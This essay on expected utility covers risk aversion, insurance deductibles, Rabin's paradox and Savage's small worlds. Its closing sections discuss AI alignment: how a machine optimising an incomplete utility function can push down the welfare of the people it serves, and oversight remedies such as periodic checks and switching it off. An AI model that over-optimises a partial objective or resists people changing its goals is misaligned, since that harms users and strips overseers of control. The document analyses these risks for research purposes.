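Suppose a homeowner has $400,000, including a house worth $300,000. Over the next year there is a 1% chance that a fire destroys the house and a 99% chance that nothing happens, so the expected loss is $3,000. With U(x) = ln x, the expected utility of going without insurance is

0.99 × ln 400,000 + 0.01 × ln 100,000 = ln 394,493

For this owner, facing the risk is as good as having $394,493 for certain, a sum economists call the certainty equivalent of the gamble. Full insurance leaves the owner with $400,000 minus the premium whether or not there is a fire, so they should buy it at any premium up to $400,000 − $394,493 = $5,507. That exceeds the expected loss by $2,507, which is the risk premium, the most the owner would give up on average to remove the uncertainty.

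An owner with a straight-line utility for money would be risk-neutral and would pay no more than $3,000 for the insurance. The logarithm is concave, so its curve gets flatter as wealth rises. Losing $300,000 therefore lowers the utility of an owner with logarithmic utility much more than gaining $300,000 would raise it. Any concave utility function makes an agent risk-averse for the same reason.

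The insurer can have the same utility function and still gain from the deal. A company with log utility and $1 billion would cover the house for as little as about $3,000.45, because losing $300,000 hardly moves it along the curve. Any premium between that and $5,507 leaves both sides better off, though a real insurer also has to cover its costs. A richer owner needs insurance less for the same reason. One with $4 million and the same house would pay at most $3,117.

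Log utility also explains why sensible investors don't just maximize their average return. *Why MEU?*, a chapter of the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, describes startups that each have a 20% chance of paying back ten times the investment and an 80% chance of paying back nothing. On average the investment doubles, but an investor who puts in all their money ten times in a row has a more than 99.9999% chance of going bankrupt. An investor with log utility would put in one ninth of their money each time.

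### Measuring risk aversion

In the 1960s the economists Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt proposed a measure of how cautious a utility function is at a given level of wealth x:

r(x) = −U″(x) / U′(x)

U′(x) is the slope of the curve, or how much utility one more dollar adds, and U″(x) is the rate at which the slope changes. Dividing U″(x) by U′(x) keeps the measure the same when all the utilities are multiplied by ten, since that changes no choices. For log utility, r(x) = 1/x, which is 0.0000025 at $400,000.

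For a small gamble, the risk premium is roughly half of r(x) times the variance, which is the average squared distance from the average payoff. A 50-50 bet to win or lose $1,000 has a variance of 1,000,000, so the homeowner would pay about $1.25 to avoid it. The same formula gives $1,114 for the fire, less than half the true figure, because it leaves out how much steeper the curve becomes over such a large loss.

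Economists mostly use two families of utility functions. Under constant absolute risk aversion (CARA),

U(x) = −e^(−rx)

and r(x) is the same number r at every level of wealth. Under constant relative risk aversion (CRRA),

U(x) = x^(1−γ) / (1 − γ), or ln x if γ = 1

and x × r(x) is the same number γ at every level. Here are the highest premiums that different owners would accept, always for a 1% chance of losing the whole house:

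| Utility function | Wealth $400,000, house $300,000 | Wealth $4 million, house $300,000 | Wealth $4 million, house $3 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARA, r = 0.0000025 | $4,443 | $4,443 | $1.18 million |
| CRRA, γ = 1 (log) | $5,507 | $3,117 | $55,069 |
| CRRA, γ = 2 | $11,650 | $3,241 | $116,505 |

A CARA owner pays the same to insure the same house however rich they are. A CRRA owner pays less as they get richer, but if the house's value grows in proportion to their wealth, they pay the same share of that value. We can predict what a CARA agent will do without knowing its wealth, which makes CARA attractive to people who want to train cautious AI agents. But a value of r that seems moderate for one house can be absurd for another. The CARA owner would pay more than $1 million to avoid a 1% risk of losing $3 million.

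Schilbach (2020), in *Psychology and Economics*, illustrates different values of γ with a person who has equal chances of ending up with $50,000 or $100,000. The certainty equivalent is $70,711 if γ is 1, $66,667 if it is 2, $58,566 if it is 5 and $51,209 if it is 30. Someone with a γ of 30 would thus give up an even chance of an extra $50,000 for little more than $1,200. Economists often assume, based on people's large decisions, that γ lies between 0 and 2.

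### The value of money and the dislike of risk

On this account, people are cautious because each additional dollar matters less to them than the last. *Why MEU?* calls this explanation strange, because caution and the value of money seem to have little to do with each other. Someone might care less about each additional dollar and still love the thrill of a bet, or value the millionth dollar as much as the first and still hate not knowing what will happen.

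Whether this is a fault depends on what the utilities are for. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method measures them through choices between gambles, so whatever makes a person cautious affects the utilities. Two homeowners may have the same utility curve, one because a fire would leave them poor and the other because they dislike uncertainty. The reason doesn't matter for predicting which policies they will buy, or for buying policies on their behalf, as long as they obey the axioms.

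The reason an owner's utility function curves does matter for decisions that involve no risk. Suppose a trustee can pay one of these owners $10,000 either in a lean year or in a good one. The trustee has a reason to pay in the lean year if the curve reflects that extra money is worth less to the owner the more they have, but not if it reflects only a dislike of uncertainty, since both payments are certain. A constructivist would reply that nobody should have used utilities for this purpose. That seems right, but it means a utility function learned from someone's gambles may be a poor guide to how much they need the money.

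### When utility has no upper limit

Log utility grows slowly but has no upper limit, so Bernoulli's problem comes back if the prizes grow fast enough. Suppose the prize for getting the first head on toss n is e^(2ⁿ) dollars. The prizes are $7.39, $54.60, $2,981, about $8.9 million, about $79 trillion, and so on. Their logarithms are 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, so the expected utility is again at least 1 + 1 + 1 + …. A player with log utility would give everything they own for a ticket, although half the time they would get back only $7.39. The same problem can be constructed for any utility function without an upper limit, because there are always prizes with utilities of 2, 4, 8 and so on.

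No casino could pay these prizes, but an agent can run into the same problem without one. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) considers an AI system in an unknown environment. The system gives some probability to every environment that a computer program could generate, and its utility depends on everything it will ever observe. De Blanc proved that if this utility function has no upper limit, and a program can find observations above any given level of utility, then the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined, so the system has no way to choose between policies. If utility has no lower limit either, the expected utility of every policy is undefined.

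A short program can describe an enormous number, so making the program a little longer reduces its probability by a modest factor but can increase the payoff by a vastly larger one. The sum over all environments therefore contains infinitely many terms of at least 1, as in the St Petersburg game.

Even when the sum is finite, very unlikely outcomes can make up most of it. If utility is proportional to the number of lives saved, a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quadrillion lives is as good as saving 1,000 for certain.

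De Blanc thinks the simplest solution may be a bounded utility function, which has both an upper and a lower limit. Other options are to rule out some environments or to base utility on something other than observations. Peter Fishburn showed in 1970 that Savage's axioms require utility to be bounded. CARA has an upper limit, since −e^(−rx) never reaches 0, but no lower limit, which is why the owner of the $3 million house would pay so much. Log utility has neither limit. Because ln 0 is minus infinity, an agent with log utility would pay all but its last cent to avoid a one-in-a-trillion chance of losing everything, which violates continuity.

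But bounded utility makes an agent extremely cautious once its utility is near the upper limit. Suppose an agent gives n years of healthy life a utility of n/(n + 1 million), which approaches 1 as n grows. It can choose either a billion years for certain or a 99.9% chance of a trillion years and otherwise nothing. The sure billion has a utility of 0.999001, and the gamble has an expected utility of 0.998999. The agent therefore takes the billion, giving up a very likely chance of a thousand times as many years to avoid a 0.1% risk of getting none. Replacing the 1 million in the formula with a larger number only moves the problem to larger prizes. The designer has to decide at what point more years should add little utility, and the axioms don't settle that choice.

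### Turning down a small bet

People may commit themselves to an upper limit without realising it. Many people would turn down a 50-50 bet to lose $100 or win $110, and presumably still would if they were somewhat richer or poorer. The economist Matthew Rabin proved in 2000 that this has absurd consequences for anyone who maximises the expected utility of their wealth and has a concave utility function.

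If someone rejects the bet at wealth w, then

½ × U(w + 110) + ½ × U(w − 100) < U(w)

and therefore

U(w + 110) − U(w) < U(w) − U(w − 100)

So the next $110 would add less utility than the last $100 did. On average, each of the next 110 dollars is worth less than 10/11 as much as each of the last 100. Because the curve gets flatter as wealth rises, a dollar at w + 110 is worth no more than the average of those 110 dollars, and a dollar at w − 100 is worth at least the average of those 100. An extra dollar at w + 110 is therefore worth less than 10/11 as much as an extra dollar at w − 100, where wealth is $210 lower.

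If the person rejects the bet at every level of wealth, the value they place on an extra dollar falls in the same way over each further $210. After gaining $2,100, they value an extra dollar at less than 39% of what it is worth to them now, and after gaining $8,400, at little more than 2%.

We can now add up the gains and losses in utility, counting a dollar at the person's present wealth as 1. The next $210 add at most 210, the $210 after that add at most 210 × 10/11, and so on, so the total gain never exceeds 210 × 11 = 2,310. Losing $210 lowers utility by at least 210, losing another $210 lowers it by at least 210 × 11/10 more, and losing $1,680, which is eight such steps, lowers it by at least 2,401 in total. The person must therefore reject a 50-50 bet to lose $1,680 or win any amount, even a billion dollars.

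Rabin's own calculation is tighter. According to *Resolving Rabin's paradox* (Bleichrodt, Doctor and colleagues, 2020), it shows that a person who turns down a 50-50 bet to lose $10 or win $11 must turn down every 50-50 bet that could lose them $100. The corresponding loss in the example above is $1,000.

The calculation only works if the person rejects the bet over a wide range of wealth, because a single refusal could come from a kink in the curve at one point. With a CRRA function, though, one refusal sets a minimum for γ. Schilbach puts that minimum at 18.2 for a person with $20,000, and it would be about 363 for the homeowner with $400,000. With log utility, the same homeowner would accept an even chance of losing $100 or winning $100.03. An agent that follows the rule and is reasonably cautious about a house fire has to be almost risk-neutral about $100.

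### What people pay for a low deductible

Insurance customers make this kind of small bet with their own money. A deductible is the part of a claim that the customer has to pay before the insurer pays anything, so choosing a lower deductible is like buying a small extra policy. Sydnor (2010), in *(Over)insuring Modest Risks*, studied these choices in a sample of 49,992 policies from a large home insurer. Schilbach reproduces the prices and choices:

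| Deductible | Average yearly premium | Share of customers |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $616 | 17% |
| $500 | $100 more than for $1,000 | 48% |
| $250 | $87 more than for $500 | 35% |
| $100 | $133 more than for $250 | 0.3% |

The average customer made 0.042 paid claims a year, or about one every 24 years. Choosing a $500 deductible instead of a $1,000 one saves $500 per claim, or $21 a year on average, but costs $100 a year. A risk-neutral customer would pay the $100 only if they expected at least one claim every five years. The homeowner with log utility would pay about four cents more than the $21. Yet 83% of customers had a deductible below $1,000.

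A utility curve that explains these choices has to bend very sharply. For new customers who chose the $500 deductible, the median lower bound on γ is about 2,000 if their wealth was $1 million, and 98 if it was $50,000. In either case, more than 99% of the new customers with a $500 or $250 deductible would have to reject every 50-50 bet that could lose them $1,000, however much they could win. These real purchases thus imply the same absurd result that Rabin derived.

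Habit is part of the explanation. When the lower deductible cost $100 extra, nearly all customers who had joined more than ten years earlier had it, compared with 67% of those who had joined within the last three years. But habit can't explain why two thirds of the newer customers paid for it. In car insurance data, Cohen and Einav (2007) found a median γ of only 0.5 but an average of 44, so some drivers were extremely cautious while most were not. In American home insurance data for 2021, Liberty Street Economics (2026) found that households with more cover tend to have higher deductibles, after controlling for premiums. This tendency is consistent with maximizing expected utility, which favours insuring large losses and bearing small ones.

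Even critics of expected utility have often conceded that it works better for large risks. *Risk Preferences in Small and Large Stakes* (Collier, Schwartz and colleagues, 2017) tested this with 103,080 flood insurance policies from a US government programme. Each household made a decision about a small risk by choosing a deductible between $500 and $5,000, and about a large risk by choosing a payout limit of up to $250,000. More than 94% chose one of the two lowest deductibles, and 77% insured the full cost of rebuilding their home.

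Almost all of these households paid more than the expected value of their policies. At such prices, a moderately risk-averse household should leave part of the loss uninsured rather than buy full cover, because the last dollars of cover cost more than they return on average and remove hardly any risk. For the median household, it takes a γ of 108 to explain the choice of deductible and at least 112 to explain the payout limit.

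It is hard to believe that people are this cautious. Everyone in the sample had bought flood insurance, but many other households go without. Somebody with a γ above 100 would not risk being underinsured, yet *Insurance*, a set of teaching notes, cites a 2014 survey in which 81% of homeowners and renters lacked enough insurance to resume their standard of living after a crisis.

### Other explanations, and the replies to Rabin

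Households may be acting as if claims were more likely than they are. *The Nature of Risk Preferences* (Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues, 2013) examined this possibility using the home and car insurance choices of 4,170 households. Because the households had more than two deductibles to choose from, the effect of exaggerating the chance of a claim could be separated from that of a curved utility function. If a household only exaggerates the chance, lowering its deductible from $500 to $250 is worth half as much to the household as lowering it from $1,000 to $500. If the cause is a steeply curved utility function, the smaller reduction is worth less than half as much, because each extra dollar lost hurts more when the loss is larger. The households acted as if a 2% chance of a claim were 8%, a 5% chance 11% and a 10% chance 16%.

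We can't tell from these choices whether the households misjudged the risk or knew it and gave it extra weight, which economists call probability weighting. An adviser would want to know, because telling households the true claim rate should change their choices only if they had misjudged it.

Collier and colleagues also found that a model that allowed for exaggerated probabilities predicted 66% of the deductibles in the flood policies correctly, compared with 47% for expected utility. But the median household, with a 1.33% yearly chance of a flood, acted as if the chance were 10% when it chose a deductible and 3.3% when it chose a payout limit, so a single mistaken belief about the chance of a flood would not explain both choices.

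Sydnor doubted that people simply misjudge the risk, since many of the customers had been with the company for over 15 years. He preferred to explain the low deductibles by loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains. But as *Insurance* points out, the premium is a loss too, so loss aversion favours a low deductible only if people think of the premium as an ordinary expense. Barseghyan and colleagues also found that loss aversion alone did not fit their data, at least in a version where people compare outcomes with what they expected. In that version, loss aversion strong enough to make a 2% chance look like 8% would make a 10% chance look like about 38%, far above the 16% the researchers found.

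The evidence for loss aversion is better for simple bets. When Bleichrodt and colleagues offered 77 students in Rotterdam a 50-50 bet to lose €10 or win €11, 88% refused. The researchers then measured how each student weighted probabilities and adjusted the odds to cancel the effect, and 87% still refused. They also described the same choice in two ways, using close to even odds. When students received €11 and were offered a bet to lose €10 or win €11, 78% declined. When they received €1 and chose between a sure €10 and a gamble on €21 or nothing, only 62% took the sure €10. In both cases the safe option left them with €11 and the risky one with €22 or €1.

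Bleichrodt and colleagues conclude that loss aversion is the only cause of Rabin's paradox. This may be too strong, because most students still avoided the gamble when they had nothing to lose. The researchers expected some caution in that case, since people also tend to give too little weight to their chance of winning.

Several economists have tried to defend expected utility against Rabin. His argument assumes that someone would reject the small bet at every level of wealth, and Cox and colleagues (2013) found something close to this. Most of their 41 German students preferred a sure €3,000 to an even chance of €2,900 or €3,110, and they made the same choice when all the sums were higher, up to a sure €110,000. Probability weighting could explain these refusals without any curvature in the utility function. Someone who treats an even chance of winning as less than 10/21, or about 48%,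 will turn down the bet to lose $100 or win $110. But this explanation saves only the idea that people care about their final wealth, because it gives up the rule of weighting utilities by their actual probabilities.

Another defence is that the axioms don't require outcomes to be levels of wealth. If utility depends on gains and losses from current wealth instead, the curve can have a kink at zero, and rejecting a small bet no longer implies absurd choices about large ones. Bleichrodt and colleagues answer that this is just another name for judging outcomes from a reference point. The defence is logically sound, but it means a person's choice between the same final sums can depend on how they are described, as it did for some of the Rotterdam students, and few people would want that in a rule for how they ought to choose.

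Someone who wants to maximize the expected utility of their wealth should therefore change how they treat small risks. In 1963 the economist Paul Samuelson considered a person who would refuse a single 50-50 bet to lose $100 or win $200, whatever their wealth. If this person maximizes expected utility, they must also refuse a series of 100 such bets, although the average gain is $5,000 and the chance of losing money overall is less than one in 2,000. Choosing a deductible every year is also a series of small bets. A customer who pays an extra $100 a year for the lower deductible spends $2,400 over 24 years and, on average, avoids one $500 loss.

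## Savage's omelette: what happens when a utility model leaves something out

The calculations for the insured house included only money. A fire can also injure people and destroy letters that no insurer can replace, so an owner who cares about these things may want a sprinkler system that wouldn't be worth its price in a model of their wealth alone. Maximising expected utility can't correct this omission, because the rule ranks acts only by the outcomes in the model.

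The best-known small example of such a model is about breakfast. In the second edition of *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) imagines a husband who offers to finish making an omelette. His wife has broken five good eggs into a bowl. A sixth egg, which may be rotten, lies beside the bowl, and he has to use it now or waste it. He can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it first, or throw it away. Savage listed the six outcomes but gave them no utilities, so the numbers here are only for illustration:

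| | Good egg | Rotten egg |
|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | Six-egg omelette: 10 | No omelette, five good eggs destroyed: 0 |
| Break into saucer | Six-egg omelette, saucer to wash: 9 | Five-egg omelette, saucer to wash: 7 |
| Throw away | Five-egg omelette, one good egg wasted: 6 | Five-egg omelette: 8 |

If the egg has a 90% chance of being good, then

EU(bowl) = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.0

EU(saucer) = 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 7 = 8.8

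EU(throw away) = 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 8 = 6.2

and the cook should break the egg into the bowl.

Now suppose the cook has a guest who has nothing else to eat. Losing the omelette then has a utility of −5 instead of 0. The expected utility of using the bowl falls to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−5) = 8.5, so the cook should use the saucer. A cook who forgot about the guest would have made no mistake in the probabilities or the arithmetic, and his preferences would have satisfied every axiom.

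### The closed-world assumption

A cook who treats the acts, states and outcome features in his model as all that matter is making a closed-world assumption. The term comes from logic and databases. Someone who finds no Tuesday flight in an airline's timetable can reasonably conclude that there isn't one, because the airline tries to list every flight. A decision model rarely comes with a guarantee that it includes everything relevant.

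The cook can leave out an act. Savage considered the objection that a ruined omelette would lead to a further decision about what to eat instead. He replied that the list of acts should include "break it into the bowl, and have toast if that goes wrong". If toast has a utility of 4, this act has an expected utility of 9.4 when there is no guest.

The cook can also leave out a state of the world. He may not know whether one rotten egg would spoil a six-egg omelette. Savage's solution was to use four states instead of two, one for each combination of whether the egg is good or rotten and whether a rotten egg would spoil the omelette.

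The outcomes in the table leave out the guest. Both "no omelette" and "no omelette and a hungry guest" fit the same cell, but the cook gave that cell a utility with only the first in mind.

Many omissions are harmless. The bowl needs washing whatever the cook does, so leaving this out of the model doesn't change how the acts compare. An omission changes the decision only if it affects some acts more than others, and by more than the gap between them. Including the guest lowers the expected utility of choosing the bowl by 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, which is more than the gap of 0.2. If the egg had been 99% likely to be good, the reduction would have been 0.05, far less than the gap of 0.92.

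Henrion and colleagues recommend this test to anyone building a model. They would add a detail only if it is likely to change the recommended decision, and they vary the numbers in the model to see which ones could change it. This is good advice for choosing between details somebody has already thought of, but it doesn't help the modeler notice one that nobody has considered, such as the guest.

### Adding up the features

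With a complete list of features, the modeller still has to choose how to combine them. The simplest method is an additive utility function, which gives each feature its own value and adds the values. With 20 yes-or-no features, it needs at most 21 numbers, whereas a full table of utilities needs more than a million.

But the method assumes that the value of one feature never depends on another. Poole and Mackworth give the example of a program that books travel, with these utilities for a flight and a hotel room on the same day:

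| | Hotel | No hotel |
|---|---|---|
| Flight | 100 | 0 |
| No flight | 10 | 20 |

Compared with having no bookings, a flight alone lowers utility by 20 and a hotel alone lowers it by 10. A program that learned these two effects and added them would calculate the utility of both bookings as 20 − 20 − 10 = −10. It would therefore book nothing, although the traveller values the complete trip at 100.

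The flight and the hotel are complements, meaning that they are worth more together than the sum of their separate values. The opposite case is substitutes, such as two outings on one day for someone who would enjoy only one. The program can handle both by adding a term for the pair. If F and H are 1 when the traveller has the booking and 0 otherwise, then

U = 20 − 20F − 10H + 110FH

gives all four utilities correctly. The designer has to know which pairs need such a term.

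The omelette example shows how an additive utility function can fail even after the missing feature is added. Suppose the cook adds "there is a guest" to his list and gives it a value of −5. The guest is there whichever act he chooses, so this lowers all three expected utilities by 5 and the bowl still has the highest. He needs to give a value to the combination of a guest and no omelette.

### Savage's small worlds

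Savage defined a state of the world as a description that leaves out nothing relevant. In principle he wanted a person to make one decision, choosing a policy for the rest of their life that covered everything that might happen. He called this the "look before you leap" principle and thought it ridiculous as practical advice, since nobody could plan even a picnic or a game of chess that way.

People therefore use what Savage called small worlds, which are models simple enough to think through because they ignore some distinctions between states. If someone cares only about the one brown egg in a dozen, "the brown egg is rotten" is a single state in their small world. It covers 2,048 states of the full dozen, because each of the other 11 eggs may be good or rotten.

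Savage also saw that the outcomes in a small world are uncertain. He imagined a man, Jones, who can buy a sedan or a convertible for $1,000, or keep the money. The value of the convertible depends on whether Jones manages to take a long holiday somewhere warm, and the value of the money depends on inflation and on whether anyone in the family falls ill, so this is not the choice between three sure things that it appears to be.

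Leaving something out of a utility model can distort the inferred probabilities as well as the utilities. Suppose a convertible is worth 3 to Jones in a sunny summer and 1 in a wet one, and he thinks the two equally likely. He can have a ticket that wins the car if the summer is sunny, or one that wins it if the summer is wet. The first has an expected utility of 1.5 and the second 0.5, so he takes the first. An observer who assumed the car was worth the same to him in any weather would conclude that Jones thinks a sunny summer more likely. Savage's formula for the probabilities implied by such choices would put his probability of a sunny summer at 1.5 / (1.5 + 0.5) = 75%. If the prize were cash worth the same to him in any weather, the formula would give 50%.

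A programmer could make the reverse mistake by multiplying the correct probability of 50% by the car's average value of 2. The program would then calculate the first ticket's value as 1 and choose a sure prize worth 1.2 instead.

The problem disappears if the event does not affect what the prize is worth, as in an ordinary lottery, where the winning numbers change nothing else in a person's life. Savage thought there was little danger of being misled in practice, but he admitted that he had no usable test for whether a small world was safe.

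*Nonlinear Utility Models Arising from Unmodelled Small World Intercorrelations* (*Management Science*, 1992) shows that Savage's axioms imply an agent should maximise expected utility within a small world only if the gambles there are independent of those in its other small worlds. Otherwise the axioms can lead to a different rule, such as one that weighs a gamble's average against its variance, or one that allows for elation and disappointment.

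A link between small worlds can change which choice is best. Suppose the price of oil is equally likely to rise or fall, and an oil worker will receive a $10,000 bonus if it rises. One ticket pays $10,000 if the price rises, and another pays $10,000 if it falls. In a model that leaves out the bonus, the tickets are identical gambles, so an expected-utility maximiser must be indifferent between them. With the bonus included, the second ticket guarantees the worker $10,000 in total, while the first gives an even chance of $20,000 or nothing, so a risk-averse worker should prefer the second.

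Someone who seems not to maximise expected utility in a small model may be maximising it over their life as a whole. This is a weak defence of most choices in laboratory experiments, because the experimenter's coin toss has nothing to do with the participant's salary. It also doesn't justify an agent using any rule it likes, because the right rule depends on how the choice is linked to what the model leaves out.

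### How far the theory reaches

Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argues that economists have ignored the limits Savage set on his theory and now treat it as the only rational way to make any decision. He compares them to people who insist on using Euclid's geometry for the surface of the Earth. Euclid's geometry works for a field, but the angles of a triangle that covers an eighth of the globe add up to 270°, not 180°.

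Savage used the words "utterly ridiculous" about planning a whole life in advance, and he still thought expected utility theory was the right one to study. Binmore instead reports that Savage said this about applying the theory outside a small world. The two positions are close in practice, because Savage agreed that people can apply the theory only by artificially narrowing their attention.

Binmore's own argument is about learning. He reads Savage as saying that a person should imagine everything they might find out, ask what they would then believe, and adjust these judgements until they are consistent. They can then update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence, because they have already considered every case. If something happens that they never considered, they lack this reason to trust the formula. *Bounded Rationality with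 Subjective Evaluations* (2026) quotes an account of the economist George Shackle's similar view that people attend only to outcomes they can imagine, and what happens may not be among them.

Naudé (2023) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making* that relying on expected utility confines AI systems to small worlds, where the problem of giving them the right values may become less urgent. He seems to confuse where the theory is justified with where people will use it. A developer can build a system around a small model and then let it act in the open world, where the model's omissions matter most.

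### People forget what they want

Savage could give no rules for choosing a small world. He thought it was a matter of judgement, but one in which people have much experience and mostly agree. Bond, Carlson and Keeney tested part of this judgement in *Generating Objectives* (2008) by asking business students to write down their objectives for a decision they knew well. The students then saw a prepared list of about 30 objectives, ticked those that were relevant to them, and matched these with the ones they had written.

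| | Choice of business school, full-time students | Choice of business school, executive students | Choice of summer internship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students with usable answers | 62 | 70 | 28 |
| Relevant objectives ticked | 13.6 | 14.3 | 14.8 |
| Of these, already written down | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Of these, recognised only on the list | 7.6 | 7.7 | 7.9 |

In all three studies the average student had missed more than half of the objectives they ticked. The students choosing an internship were facing the decision at the time and had a week to think about it, but they did no better.

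The students had missed objectives that mattered to them. The executive students ranked their objectives a week later, so that they would be less likely to remember which were their own, and 35% had failed to write down the one they ranked first. The internship students rated the importance of each objective from 1 to 9, and the ones they had missed averaged 6.8, compared with 7.4 for the ones they had written down.

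The students don't seem to have ticked whatever looked respectable. When the researchers added an objective that nobody had mentioned, mentoring other employees, it scored only 2.9. The prepared list may still have persuaded some students to care about things that hadn't mattered to them before, and we can't tell from the ratings whether a student was persuaded or was remembering something that already mattered.

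Bond and colleagues also describe a real case at Seagate, a disc-drive company. Keeney interviewed 12 executives about the aims of its new software business and combined their answers into a list of 39 objectives. On average, each executive had mentioned 14 of them, or 36%, and only one had mentioned more than half. This comparison is harsher than the others because it measures each person against what all 12 had said. However, the executives agreed afterwards that the full list was what the company wanted.

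The students and executives may still have chosen well, since a forgotten objective does no harm if the best option is the same without it. But their omissions suggest that asking people what they want is a poor way to write a utility function. Bond, Carlson and Keeney found in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (2010) that people think neither broadly nor deeply enough about their aims. They got people to produce more objectives, without any loss of quality, by giving them the names of categories or by telling them that important objectives were missing and challenging them to do better. Giving people sample objectives helped less.

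### What a machine does with an incomplete list

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) likens the designer of an AI system to someone drafting a contract. Both must put what they want into written terms, and both will leave things out. The other party may then do exactly what the terms reward.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when leaving something out of a utility function is harmful. In their model, a person cares about several features of the world, and more of any feature is better. Resources are limited, so beyond some point a machine can raise one feature only by lowering another. The machine maximizes a utility function that includes only some of the features.

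Their example is a system that recommends posts to the users of a website. The designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and adds the four together. The machine's utility function includes only the first two, because they are easier to measure. The squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100, which represents the users' limited attention. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each and the other two at 7 each, and that the machine shifts resources evenly from the second pair to the first:

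| | Start | Midway | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue and engagement, each | 1 | 5 | 7.1 |
| Diversity and well-being, each | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Machine's utility | 2 | 10 | 14.1 |
| Designer's utility | 16 | 20 | 14.1 |

At first, optimising the incomplete utility function raises the designer's utility from 16 to its maximum of 20. But the machine keeps optimising, and the designer's utility falls below where it started. So good results from a weak optimiser are no evidence that the same utility function is safe for a stronger one.

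The loss stops at 14.1 only because, in this example, pushing diversity or well-being below zero would free no more resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem is about worlds where cutting a feature further always frees something. It has two conditions:

- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad for the person. In mathematical terms, for every level of utility u, the set of possible states that are worth at least u to the person is compact, which here means closed and bounded.
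- At least one omitted feature can fall far enough before it reaches its minimum.

Under these conditions, the machine eventually pushes the person's utility below any level we name. This happens no matter which features the designer includes, as long as at least one is missing, and no matter how the machine optimises.

The proof starts with the set of all possible states that are worth at least u to the person. Because this set is compact, one of its states is the best by the machine's utility function. From that state, the machine can lower an omitted feature a little and use the resources to raise a listed one. The new state has higher machine utility than any state in the set, so it must lie outside the set and be worth less than u to the person. A machine that keeps raising its utility towards the highest possible value therefore has to leave the set.

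The converse of the theorem also holds. If the first condition fails, a machine can maximise some incomplete utility function without the person's utility staying below a certain level. For example, if two features require the same resources and the person would always trade one for the other at an equal rate, moving resources between them does no harm. The first condition usually holds when features have diminishing returns, because a person who already has a lot of one feature gains less from more of it than they lose from a cut to another.

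The most questionable assumption is that lowering an omitted feature always frees resources for a listed one. A website so unpleasant that its users leave earns no advertising revenue, so a machine that maximises revenue has a reason to protect at least some of their well-being. The theorem also describes a machine that never stops optimising, and it doesn't specify how quickly the harm occurs.

### Making room for surprises

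The cook could add a catch-all state, "something I haven't thought of", and give it a probability of, say, 5%. If he gives every act the same utility in this state, his decision stays the same, because all the differences in expected utility shrink by the same proportion. To change his decision, the state would have to be worse for the bowl than for the saucer. The bowl's lead from the ordinary states shrinks to 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19, so the saucer has the higher expected utility if a surprise would be more than 0.19 / 0.05 = 3.8 worse when he had used the bowl.

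He has some reason to think it would be worse, since an egg in the bowl can't be taken out again. But he can't estimate the difference for events he can't describe. A catch-all is probably most useful as a reminder to favour acts that can be undone, though its probability could at least be estimated from how often similar models have missed something.

The cook could also wait and revise his model when he learns more. Dietrich (2018), in *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness*, extends Savage's theory to cover such revisions. He distinguishes a list of states or outcomes that is incomplete from one that is too coarse. A planner choosing a site for a nuclear power plant on an island might not have thought of a tsunami, or might have thought of one without considering which direction it would come from.

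Dietrich proves that an agent whose preferences satisfy six axioms maximises expected utility at every stage and revises its model by fixed rules. The agent preserves the relative probabilities of events whose meaning hasn't changed. It also preserves the utilities of outcomes whose meaning hasn't changed, apart from a possible change of zero and unit. A third rule requires that enough probabilities never change. Suppose the cook realises that the sixth egg may be hard-boiled and gives this a probability of 20%. The probabilities that the egg is good or rotten were 90% and 10%, so they fall to 72% and 8%, which keeps the ratio at nine to one.

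The rules keep a revision from disturbing the rest of the model, but they do not determine the 20%. They also do not determine the −5 for the guest, because "no omelette" is now a different outcome.

Binmore has proposed a way to get new probabilities from the old ones. The cook gave a 90% probability to the egg being good. If he then discovers that an egg that looks and smells good may carry salmonella, the probability that he has such an egg is between 0 and 90%. Binmore would average these two limits. The arithmetic mean is 45%, and the geometric mean, which he finds more attractive, is 0. Neither figure would help the cook much, because he needs to find out how common salmonella is.

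Revising the model also can't undo the act once the egg has been broken into the bowl. This is another reason to prefer reversible acts while the model is likely to change.

### Doubting the utility function, and limiting side effects

A machine can instead treat the utility function as uncertain. If the cook thinks there is a 50% chance of a hungry guest, losing the omelette has an expected utility of −2.5. The bowl is then worth 8.75, less than the saucer's 8.8, so he should use the saucer. He could do better by asking whether there is a guest, then using the bowl if there isn't and the saucer if there is. That averages 0.5 × 9.0 + 0.5 × 8.8 = 8.9, so asking is worth up to 0.1 to him.

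This gives a machine a reason to consult people, and it could learn their utilities from the answers. But the cook asks about a guest only because he has already thought there might be one. Similarly, a machine that is unsure how much weight to give each feature on its list still gives no weight to a feature that isn't on it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell let the person check the state of the world at regular intervals, when the person can give the machine a new utility function with new features or switch it off. Between checks, the machine could still destroy a large amount of an omitted feature for a tiny gain, so they also assume that it never wastes resources. Each small step then makes the person better off if the machine's utility function contains the features that add the most utility at that moment for the resources they use.

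In the recommendation example, these are revenue and engagement until all four features reach 5. At that point the guarantee ends, and the designer should stop the machine. The designer has to notice in time, so the machine must not change the world faster than people can respond, and it must not prevent them from changing its utility function.

The last remedy is to forbid side effects. If the machine must leave every omitted feature as it was, any gain by its own utility function is a gain for the person too. But the machine may then be unable to do anything useful. With diversity and well-being fixed at 7, the recommendation system can't improve on its starting point, although the designer's utility could rise from 16 to 20.

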